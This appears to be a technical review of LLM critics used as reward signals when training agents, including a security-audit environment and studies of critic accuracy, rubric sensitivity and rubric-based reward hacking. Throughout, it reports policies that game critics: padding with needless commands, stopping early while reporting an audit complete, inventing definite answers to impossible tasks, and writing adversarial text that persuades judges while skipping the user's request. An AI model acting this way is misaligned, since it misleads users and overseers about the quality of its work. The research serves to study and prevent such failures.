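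A critic's free-form scores lack the guarantee because they are never deducted later. In the earlier example of a four-command repair, the agent kept all 2.4 points that the critic gave its steps. Treating the running total of the critic's scores as the potential would restore the guarantee, but only by cancelling the scores at the end of the episode. A language-model agent's state is all the text so far, so each history can have its own potential, and every score is then a difference between two potentials. Because the potential must return to zero at the end, the environment would have to deduct 2.4 points when the episode closes. Free-form step scores can therefore change an episode's ranking only because they lack the guarantee.

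Developers often want that influence, since the critic is meant to capture preferences that the final check misses. But the policy may learn to collect the scores without doing better work, for example by padding with mediocre commands, which Kube Sec Gym's reward permits. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit. It also reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that summing step rewards is a main cause of reward hacking with step-level reward models. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by valuing a step by the lowest reward that follows it instead of the sum. Under that rule, a run of sixteen commands that score 0.6 each is worth 0.6, the same as a single such command.

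The critic could also estimate how close the cluster is to being secure, instead of grading the command, and the environment could use the estimates as potentials. Reviewers could then change their estimates during training without changing which policy is best, and a mistaken estimate would only slow learning. The CISO's preference for short audits and minimal repairs would have to go into the final reward, where a change of standard does change which policy is best.

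### When a higher standard helps

Raising the standard can help when a reviewer no longer distinguishes between a policy's attempts. Suppose four attempts deserve 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and the reviewer passes anything above 0.5. All four pass, so the policy learns nothing. With the bar at 0.65, two pass and two fail, and the policy can learn from the difference. With the bar at 0.95, all four fail and the policy again learns nothing. The useful bar therefore depends on what the policy currently produces. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that a reward model that separates the outputs of one policy well may hardly separate those of another, so different policies need different reward models. They compare policies at the start of training and do not study switching reward models during a run, but the reasoning carries over to an agent that has improved.

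Raising the standard is only one remedy, though. A critic that reported the four values directly would separate the attempts under the existing standard, as long as it could reliably distinguish 0.55 from 0.60. Harder tasks can also restore the differences without changing what counts as success, which makes later results easier to compare with earlier ones. Raising the standard makes most sense when the critic can reliably answer only coarse questions, such as whether a repair is complete, and the developer can't easily make the tasks harder.

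The differences that a stricter standard detects also matter, because GRPO will amplify any difference that breaks a tie, including a confident tone or a tidy report. Attempts that all deserve a pass differ little in quality, so a stricter critic has to judge most carefully where judging is hardest. Subtracting a constant from every score would avoid that risk but would also teach the agent nothing new. A stricter standard is therefore defensible when it separates good attempts for reasons a real expert would accept, some current attempts can meet it, and the same reviewer scores every attempt in a group. Promotion should depend on a success measure that stays fixed while the critic changes.

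Changing the criteria needs a further justification, because the agent may lose what the old criteria taught it. That loss is acceptable if the auditor's lessons were only a temporary aid to training. If the finished agent should both verify its repairs and keep them short, it is safer to score both qualities from the start, with fixed weights.

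## Tests of critics on fixed material: accuracy and response to a changed rubric

The calculations above took the critic's scores as given. Researchers can more easily study whether a language model applies a standard correctly if they don't train anything. They give the model cases with known answers and count its mistakes. Security suits this kind of test because a vulnerability that someone has found and fixed has a known location in the code.

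### Missed flaws

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built two tests from confirmed vulnerabilities in Airbnb's bug bounty reports, outside penetration tests and internal reports. They kept only vulnerabilities that a specific code change had fixed, so each flaw must have been present just before the fix and absent just after it. In the first test, a reviewing agent read the code change that had introduced the flaw (40 cases, each confirmed by hand). In the second, it searched the whole repository as it stood just before the fix (49 cases). A second model, which was given the answer, judged whether the reviewer's findings would have mitigated the flaw.

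GPT-5.5 did best on code changes, finding 57% of the flaws (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on repositories, finding 69% (56% to 81%). The intervals are wide because the samples are small. GPT-5.5's result also came after a round of automatic prompt tuning, which can overfit when no cases are held back. These discovery rates don't measure false alarms.

The rates fall much further when the reviewer has to search unfamiliar projects for serious flaws. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, tested reviewers on flaws from 371 public advisories about open-source software, all of high or critical severity and reproducible on a local machine. Their best agent found the listed flaw in 11.3% of cases, and OpenAI's commercial product Codex Security found it in 9.2%. These figures leave out any real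 flaws the reviewers found that the advisories don't list.

A simulated auditor often has an easier task. In *Kube Sec Gym*, the scenario designer chooses the faults, so the critic can be told what to look for. The discovery rates are more relevant to flaws the agent introduces during a repair, because nobody has listed those in advance.

### False alarms

Static scanners search source code for risky patterns without running it, and they flag a lot of safe code. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave these alerts to language-model agents and asked which were real. They mainly used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs. The correct answers are known because 1,415 of the programs contain planted vulnerabilities and the other 1,325 are safe. At least one of four scanners flagged more than 92% of the safe programs. The best combination of model and agent software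 cut that to 6.3%.

One of the safe programs stores a user's input under one key of a table, reads a harmless fixed value from another key, and passes the fixed value to the operating system. Two scanners report a possible command injection because they don't track which key holds which value. A critic that made the same mistake would penalize an agent for correct code, and the agent could regain the reward by rewriting the code to remove the pattern.

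On alerts from after its training data ended, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5% of false alarms when working as an agent and 36.4% when answering a plain prompt. Xiong and Zhang attribute the gain mainly to moving between files and working over several turns, which is a reason to let a critic inspect the system instead of only reading a transcript. But the percentages match 21 and 8 out of 22, so the sample may be very small. Agent software didn't help every model, and the setups that dismissed the most alerts risked dismissing real vulnerabilities too.

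Results on large, current projects are worse. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports high false discovery rates, meaning a large share of the reported flaws were not flaws. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex label 6,442 reports as true or false and then checked a sample, so the reference answers also come mostly from a language model. Small open models do badly even on single files. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), researchers ran three of them on 224 files, and all three flagged harmless code as vulnerable.

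Adding more critics doesn't reliably remove false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### What each error pays for

Let f again be the share of flawed work that the critic passes, and m the share of sound work that it rejects. If a pass earns 1 and a rejection 0, sound work earns 1 − m on average and flawed work earns f. The average benefit of doing the work properly is therefore

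1 − m − f

With f = 0.43 and m = 0.2, the benefit is 0.37. If the errors were random, training would still favour sound work, but with more noise.

But a critic's errors, both missed flaws and false alarms, tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of cases. If the critic never notices a missing permission check, f is 1 for that flaw, and an agent that leaves the check out receives full reward for unsafe work. It may even earn more, since a shorter program gives the critic less to object to. Some monitoring programs legitimately need broad access to a computing cluster, and a critic that always objects to broad access would train the agent to remove it and break the monitoring.

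Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measures the same quantity under the name "paired discrimination", the critic's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. The runs come from a simulated support desk, where a program inserts one fault into a correct run, so the label is exact. The critic, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault leave the final reply unchanged, so the critic's input was identical to its input from the clean run and it could not have detected them. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, which would look like partial success if it had not flagged the clean runs just as often.

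When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. Faults in a scripted support desk are probably easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, but the test shows that a detection rate is misleading without the false-alarm rate on clean runs.

Programmatic checks also make errors. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of more than 1,300 web-agent attempts with expert labels, showed that rule-based checks often reject valid attempts. An agent that finds an unexpected but correct solution may therefore need a critic to get credit for it.

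### Long attempts

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics can pick the better of two complete attempts at a task that requires tools. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs. Many of the worse attempts look similar to the better one but break a constraint or invent a tool's output. A panel of language models chose the labels, and two people checked a sample of 291 pairs.

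Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, 69.96%, compared with 50% for guessing. No critic was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate at judging refusals of unsafe requests (84.80%) but scored below chance on the hard multi-turn planning tasks (45.82%).

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several critics did worse than chance. It fell most for critics that read both attempts at once, probably because they have twice as much to read. The evidence for the drop above 32,000 tokens is weak, though, because only a few pairs can be that long, even with both attempts counted. The longest single attempt in the benchmark has about 30,000 tokens, and the averages for each type of task range from about 1,200 to 6,600.

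*AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on single steps, shows a milder decline. On the longest quarter of attempts, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.49 percentage points in labelling steps and by 10.79 to 21.67 points in locating the first error, depending on the model. The second drop matters more for step-level feedback, because a critic that misplaces the first error penalises the wrong action. The critics also struggled to distinguish acceptable exploration from wasteful repetition and from necessary exhaustive search, all of which occur in a security audit.

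Kube Sec Gym keeps attempts short by limiting them to 16 commands, but a full description of a cluster can be thousands of tokens long, and truncating it can hide a correct repair from the critic.

Some of the mistakes critics made on Plan-RewardBench would teach an agent bad habits. Critics often preferred attempts with unnecessary tool calls to direct answers, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. Under step-level scoring, this bias would add to the incentive to pad an attempt with extra steps. Critics also overlooked a safety violation at the end of an attempt if the earlier steps had gone well.

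### One standard in three wordings

If a critic's standards change while an agent is being trained, the critic has to follow its current rubric rather than a habit from its own training. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied this in *Reliable to Expressive* for safety judges, which are critics that label a model's response safe or unsafe. They had each critic judge the same 520 human-labelled prompts and responses on financial risks, such as fraud and market manipulation, under each of three rubrics. The first rubric, in the style of the HarmBench benchmark, tests whether the response carries out a particular harmful behaviour. The second, in the style of Google's ShieldGemma, tests whether it violates a stated policy. The third tests whether it helps an attacker achieve a malicious financial goal.

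The figures are percentages of correct labels, and the range is the gap between a critic's best and worst rubric.

| Critic | HarmBench style | ShieldGemma style | Financial | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 75.00 | 59.62 | 84.23 | 24.61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.00 | 92.50 | 89.81 | 7.50 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 91.35 | 85.19 | 85.96 | 6.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 92.69 | 92.23 | 94.62 | 2.39 |
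| gpt-oss-20B | 90.96 | 92.23 | 92.31 | 1.35 |
| Trained on fixed rubrics | 93.16 | 91.72 | 92.37 | 1.44 |
| Trained on fixed and varied rubrics, mixed from the start | 92.84 | 89.84 | 89.24 | 3.60 |
| Trained with varied rubrics added gradually | 94.23 | 94.12 | 94.88 | 0.76 |

The last three critics started from gemma-3-12b-it. Lim and colleagues trained them on about 28,000 examples with fixed, human-written criteria, and gave two of them about 27,000 more with varied rubrics. To make the varied rubrics, they gave GPT-4.1 a prompt, a response and its human label, and asked for a short list of criteria that justified the label. They had a model apply each rubric to the example it was written for, and discarded the rubric if the verdict didn't match the label.

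In the gradual version, the first two of ten training rounds used only fixed rubrics. The share of varied rubrics then rose by ten percentage points per round, reaching 80% in the last. This order is meant to teach reliable decisions first and variety afterwards, because the generated rubrics are noisier than the human ones. Mixing in the varied rubrics from the start did worse than leaving them out.

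Most of the gain in stability came from the fixed rubrics, which cut the range from 6.16 to 1.44 points. Gradually adding the varied ones cut it to 0.76 and raised average accuracy from 92.42% to 94.41%. That accuracy gain amounts to about ten more correct labels on 520 cases, and the main results come from one training run per method, so chance may explain part of the gain. When Lim and colleagues reworded the financial rubric without changing its meaning, the final critic's accuracy stayed between 94.81% and 95.00%.

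They also looked at cases where their critic was right and at least two of four general-purpose models were wrong. In one, a user asked for a script to flood a bank customer with log-in approval requests until the customer accepted one. The response opened with a warning and then gave nearly complete code. All four models classified it as safe because it was labeled educational in its own text. More generally, text inside the reviewed material can sway a critic, and an agent under training controls much of that text.

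The study doesn't show that one model can apply several standards. Each response had the same correct label under all three rubrics, so a critic that ignored the rubric and applied one memorised standard would have a range of zero. The training data have the same gap. Lim and colleagues kept a generated rubric only if it led to the existing label, so the data never included a response that became unacceptable under a stricter rubric. Lim and colleagues suggest that an organisation could update such a critic by rewriting its rubric instead of retraining it. This is plausible, but testing it would require attempts on which an auditor and a CISO disagree, and the critic would have to give each one's answer when told to.

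Stricter rubrics also create more opportunities for error. Lim and colleagues count a response as safe only if it meets every criterion. Under that rule, if a critic wrongly fails sound work on each criterion 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, it rejects 18% of sound work with ten criteria (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 33% with twenty. A CISO who adds criteria may therefore reject more sound work, even if the critic judges each criterion as accurately as before.

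### Does an expert persona improve judgement?

Telling a critic to judge as a penetration tester might make it better at finding flaws, or might only make it harsher. Its average score doesn't show which has happened. Suppose a neutral critic flags 60% of flawed attempts and 20% of sound ones. If the persona raises those figures to 80% and 40%, the difference is still 40 points, so the critic is harsher but no better at telling flawed attempts from sound ones. If the persona raises only the first figure to 80%, the critic's judgement has improved.

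The wording of a prompt can change a critic's accuracy as well as its severity. Llama-Guard-3-8B caught about 73% of unsafe responses under the HarmBench-style rubric, 84% under the ShieldGemma-style rubric and 95% under the financial rubric. A rough calculation from these rates and its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 22%, 78% and 32% of safe responses, respectively. It was harsher under the ShieldGemma-style rubric than under the HarmBench-style one, but it flagged safe and unsafe responses at such similar rates that it was almost useless at telling them apart. These results compare whole rubrics, not personas, but adding a persona also changes the wording, so a developer who adds one should measure both rates before and after.

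The security tests support detailed instructions better than job titles. Wang, Ng and colleagues list role play among the ways people supply expertise to auditing agents, but they tested written procedures, which a language model developed by trial and error over past cases. These grew to 1,616 and 2,177 lines. With the model unchanged, one procedure raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 produced a working exploit from 1.1% to 6.2%. A procedure evolved with a stronger model raised the match rate of the smaller Qwen3.6-27B from 2.4% to 6.5%. A one-line role contains none of this guidance, so any benefit would have to come from knowledge the model already has but doesn't otherwise use.

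### Rubrics that reward a false success

Many training systems have a language model write the rubric as well as apply it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 169 tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Each task supplies a closed set of documents and requires a conclusion they don't support, so the honest response is to explain why the task can't be completed. In one example, the documents report no trials of ivermectin for preventing COVID-19, and the task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents it. Under a rubric written by Claude Sonnet, answering 0.0% earned full marks on one criterion, on the grounds that no trials had taken place. This false answer scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

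In the test, a model first writes a rubric from the task and documents, with no hint that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5, acting as the attacker, then reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximise the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Opus 5 compares the attacker's answer with a certificate that lists permitted and forbidden claims. A rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

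Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics that were exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, the share ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics written to follow the certificates were never exploited. The impossible tasks can therefore be graded, and the problem is the generated criteria. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced but did not eliminate exploitation on the difficult tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5, the rate fell from 67% to 49%.

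The absolute rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that compared answers with the certificates. The exploited share was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The range of 8% to 26% comes from the checker that found the fewest violations, so it may be too low, but no one knows which checker is most accurate. An audit also found that some of the prepared honest answers left out points that the certificates require.

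A security agent can face the same kind of task, such as certifying that nobody used a stolen password when the relevant logs are missing. A rubric that awards points for a definite verdict would reward the agent for making one up.

### Scoring the same work twice

When Qin and colleagues reran their test under identical conditions, the result changed for 3 of 22 tasks, or 13.6%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be much lower or higher, but even modest inconsistency matters when GRPO compares a small group of attempts. If each verdict departs from its usual value with probability e, independently, two verdicts differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A rate of 0.136 implies that e is about 0.073. In a group of eight equally good attempts, the chance of at least one stray verdict is 1 − 0.927⁸, or about 46%. GRPO would treat the stray verdict as a real difference in quality. Taking the majority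 of three verdicts on each attempt would cut the chance to about 12%, but would require three times as many verdicts.

Writing a new rubric adds further variation. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and on 27 tasks only some of the six were exploitable. A curriculum that generates a new rubric at each stage could therefore close one loophole and open another without anyone intending to change the standard.

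Other tests found more stability. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, three critics agreed on 94.1% of items and ranked the agents identically. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), which tests agents on questions about videos, scores for whole attempts stayed stable when the researchers reworded the rubric or replaced the critic. However, agreement between models doesn't show that each would give the same score twice, and the OpenSSL case shows that many models can agree on an error.

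### Why a rare error can matter most

A fixed test weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the test set. Training changes those frequencies, because attempts that earn more reward become more common. Consider a policy that works honestly in 999 attempts out of 1,000 and passes the critic 30% of the time. In the remaining attempt, it uses a trick that always passes but doesn't solve the task. As a simple model of training, suppose that each round reproduces every kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate. The ratio of tricks to honest attempts after n rounds is

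(1/999) × (1/0.3)ⁿ

It exceeds 1 after six rounds, so by then the policy uses the trick more often than not. Real training is slower and less regular, but it also shifts the policy toward the trick.

A test set of 500 attempts from the original policy would have a 61% chance of containing no example of the trick. A single example would lower the critic's measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but an agent learns to exploit an error it can trigger at will. Two critics that both score 95% can therefore train very different agents, depending on whether the policy can find and repeat their errors.

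ImpossibleRubrics comes closer to training conditions because its attacker deliberately looks for errors. The test is harsher than most training in that the attacker can read the rubric, which a policy usually can't. But the attacker doesn't learn from its scores, whereas a policy learns from thousands of scored attempts, so Qin and colleagues don't treat their exploitation rates as an upper limit.

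## Training experiments with a critic that stays the same

If the tasks, critic and rubric stay the same throughout training, a widening gap between the critic's scores and the quality of the work must come from changes in the policy. Experiments with a fixed critic therefore provide a baseline for judging critics that change. If reward rises while quality falls under both kinds of critic, a developer can't simply blame the changes in the critic.

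Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a critic's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A critic's score combines the work's true quality, the critic's bias and noise. Bias is anything the critic consistently rewards that doesn't improve the work, such as a confident tone. Noise is whatever varies from one verdict to the next. One definition of reward hacking is that average bias rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. In ordinary training, a developer sees only the combined score, so researchers either estimate quality separately with stronger critics or add a bias of known size.

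### Rising scores from a weak critic

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used stronger critics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer medical questions in some runs and science questions in others. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. The training critic marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared 16 answers to each question.

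Mahmoud and colleagues ran the experiment in each subject once with a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never affected training. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak critic agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong critic agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. They checked the panel against human graders, but they treat it as a stronger reference and not as the truth.

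To find out how much of the rising reward the policy had earned, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training critic marks it as met at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

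If newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two members reject doesn't count as wrong, so the measure is conservative.

| Subject | Training critic | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
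| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak critic, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong critic, the two scores stayed close together.

The starting rates of 39% and 63% are high compared with the weak critic's ordinary error rates, but noise can produce high rates without any learning. Suppose a policy that never changes meets 30% of the criteria, and the critic credits 90% of the met criteria and 15% of the unmet ones, with fresh random errors at each checkpoint. About 77% of the new credits will be wrong, because verdicts that switch from one checkpoint to the next are mostly mistakes. The rise in the rate during training is also ambiguous. If a policy gains ten earned and four false credits early in training, and three earned and four false credits later, the rate doubles from 29% to 57% although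 the number of false credits stays the same.

HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence that quality fell. GPT-4.1 graded the responses in this experiment. The policy trained with the weak critic peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost a quarter of its earlier gain but still scored higher than the untrained policy. Nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop at step 200. The policy trained with the strong critic finished at 0.316.

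When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-critic medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies received higher scores from the panel. They ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

A strong critic might only postpone the decline, not prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, their reference critic. When these critics scored without reasoning first, every policy trained with them ended up hacking the reward, whatever the critic's size. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training critic while the reference critic's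 scores fell. With larger critics, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter runs with the strong critic stopped at about 475. The step counts are not directly comparable because the two groups used different batch sizes, but an exploitation rate that is steady over one run might not stay steady in a longer one.

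### Credit for work left undone

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from their four runs by the mistake the critic made. In 36.0% of cases, the critic gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it credited the answer with something the answer never stated, often by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29.4%, it matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or an answer on the right general topic.

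Suppose a security audit has three findings: a privileged container, a password in plain text and a missing network rule. The rubric's only criterion is that the agent closes all three. The agent closes two and reports that the audit is complete, and the critic marks the criterion as met. Closing the third finding would earn nothing extra. If shorter episodes earn a larger final bonus, as in *Kube Sec Gym*, an agent that closes all three earns less than one that stops early, so GRPO will make stopping early more common.

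With three separate criteria of equal weight, the incomplete repair would earn two thirds of the reward, and the agent would have to close the last finding to earn the rest. A programmatic check would be even better for these faults, since code can read the state of a container or a network rule. The other two mistakes are harder to prevent by splitting criteria. A critic may read that the agent moved a password to secure storage and assume that the agent also revoked the exposed password, or it may accept a restriction on incoming traffic when the criterion requires one on outgoing traffic.

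The weak critic made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The same models sorted the cases from every run, so biases in those models may account for some of this similarity. The critics made these mistakes even though the grading prompt told them to reject a criterion if any required part was missing. Adding such an instruction to make a simulated auditor stricter may therefore help little, whereas splitting the criterion changes what the critic has to decide.

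### What the rubric leaves out

Even a critic that applies every criterion correctly can train a worse policy if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained under the strong critic with those of the original model. The panel chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

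The critics without the rubric also scored individual qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained policy's answers were on average 2.8 times as long as the original model's.

The rubrics are a plausible cause of the decline. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is a correlation. They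 didn't retrain the policy with more weight on errors to see whether the decline disappeared.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this kind of failure as overfitting to one estimate of the right criteria. An expert could have written many reasonable rubrics for the same question, and the policy learns the peculiarities of the one it is trained on.

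The critics without the rubric, however, applied a different standard, which penalised what the training rubric had encouraged. Under their instructions, conciseness was one of five qualities, and a short, accurate answer was better than a long list with several errors. The reversal shows that the two standards conflict. The trained policy's HealthBench score had also risen, but HealthBench rubrics, too, mostly reward the presence of content. Physicians would have to compare the answers themselves to decide which standard is closer to good medical advice.

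Training with a stronger critic reduced the drop in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the critics without the rubric scored the trained policy's overall quality 2.26 points below the original model's after training with the weak critic, and 0.95 points below after training with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

A simulated security expert would have the equivalent problem if its rubric rewarded each vulnerability a report mentions without penalising false findings, or rewarded each repair without checking whether the payment service still runs. The first rubric needs a change of criteria that adds a penalty for false findings. Making it stricter by demanding more findings would make the problem worse.

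### When the reference critic makes the same mistake

Checking a training critic against a stronger one fails if the policy finds answers that both overrate. Liu and colleagues encountered this with critics that reason before scoring. These critics, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference critic's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Policies trained with them earned almost the maximum score from the training critic, and this time the reference critic's scores also rose, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster.

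Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned an adversarial style. The answers avoided doing what the user had asked and contained text that served to persuade the critic that this was appropriate. All 100 answers they read from one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had this style. They rewrote the reference critic's instructions to target the pattern, but the critic still failed to recognise it.

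The style also worked on another critic, GPT-4.1, which served as the judge on the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing each answer with one from a baseline system. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that a critic from another company would not have. But GPT-4.1 had a different prompt and scoring method, and the policy had never trained against it.

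Agreement with the reference critic on a fixed test did not predict any of this. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) multiplied by 100.

| Training critic | Agreement with the reference critic | Result of training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.72 | High scores from the training critic only |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the reference critic's reasoning | 85.99 | High scores from the training critic only |
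| 4B, reasoning, taught with the reference critic's reasoning | 85.94 | High scores from both critics, through adversarial answers |

The last two critics agreed with the reference critic almost equally often, but training with them had opposite effects on the reference critic's scores. A likely explanation is that a critic taught to reason like the reference also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the taught critic can exploit the reference too.

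The exploitation rate would miss this failure because it counts only credits that the reference panel rejects. Using models from three companies on the panel makes a shared weakness less likely but can't rule one out. GPT-OSS-120B, which failed to recognise the adversarial style, was also the strong training critic in the medical and science runs. Nothing indicates that the policies in those runs found a similar style, but 92% agreement doesn't show that a critic is safe to optimise against indefinitely. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading the answers, which takes little time and doesn't depend on any critic's score.

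### What determines which flaw the policy finds

A critic usually has several flaws, and a policy may exploit them at different times or not at all. To study the timing, Wang and colleagues added known flaws to a critic. One critic scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 when it detected a chosen feature. An answer worth 0.4 that contained the feature scored 0.9, more than a plain answer worth 0.7. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received only the total as its reward, while the researchers could track the two parts separately.

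Wang and colleagues tested four features as biases: particular words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. They used each in one run on instruction-following tasks and one on medical tasks, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the rewarded feature may have been too rare in the policy's answers for the policy to learn it. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the total score had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

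Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and it began earlier when the feature tended to occur in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On the medical tasks, hacking began at step 460 for self-praise (odds ratio 0.57), step 91 for particular words (0.91) and step 68 for tone (1.02). The order was the same in the instruction-following runs. Training reinforces the feature and good work together when they occur in the same answers, but when the feature accompanies poor work, the lower rubric score partly cancels the bonus.

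The pattern comes from only six runs, but it is relevant to a simulated auditor. A confident closing summary is probably more common in successful audits than failed ones, so if the critic overrates such summaries, a policy should learn to exploit that flaw early. The flaw would also be hard to see at first, because the summaries would become more common while the audits were still improving.

The damage varied with the feature too. The table gives scores on related benchmarks after training.

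| Training reward | IFBench, instruction following | HealthBench, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Bonus for tone | No hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three instruction-following policies that hacked the reward ended up scoring below the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, some of them lost little or nothing, perhaps because the model that grades it also gives higher scores for the features that earned reward in training.

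Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict exploitation before training, using flaws that real critics already had. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems, and a critic compared each answer with the correct one. Earlier work had identified 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers that some critics accept as correct. For each kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated an exposure:

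exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × share of them the critic wrongly accepts

Each step had 256 answers. If the critic accepts one kind of wrong answer 90% of the time but the policy produces it in only 0.4% of answers, the exposure is about 0.9 wrongly rewarded answers per step. If the critic accepts another kind 60% of the time and the policy produces it in 4% of answers, the exposure is about 6.1. The policy should exploit the second kind first, although the critic is better at rejecting it.

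Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. The critic's error rate alone predicted the correct kind in 6 runs, and the policy's habits alone predicted it in 2. Exploitation began after the policy had collected roughly 200 to 800 wrongly rewarded answers of a given kind, so a flaw with twice the exposure was exploited in about half as many steps.

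One comparison supports the earlier argument that a critic's accuracy on a fixed test can mislead. On hard problems, the policy exploited a critic with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related critic with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate critic was more likely to accept the particular empty answers that the policy produced.

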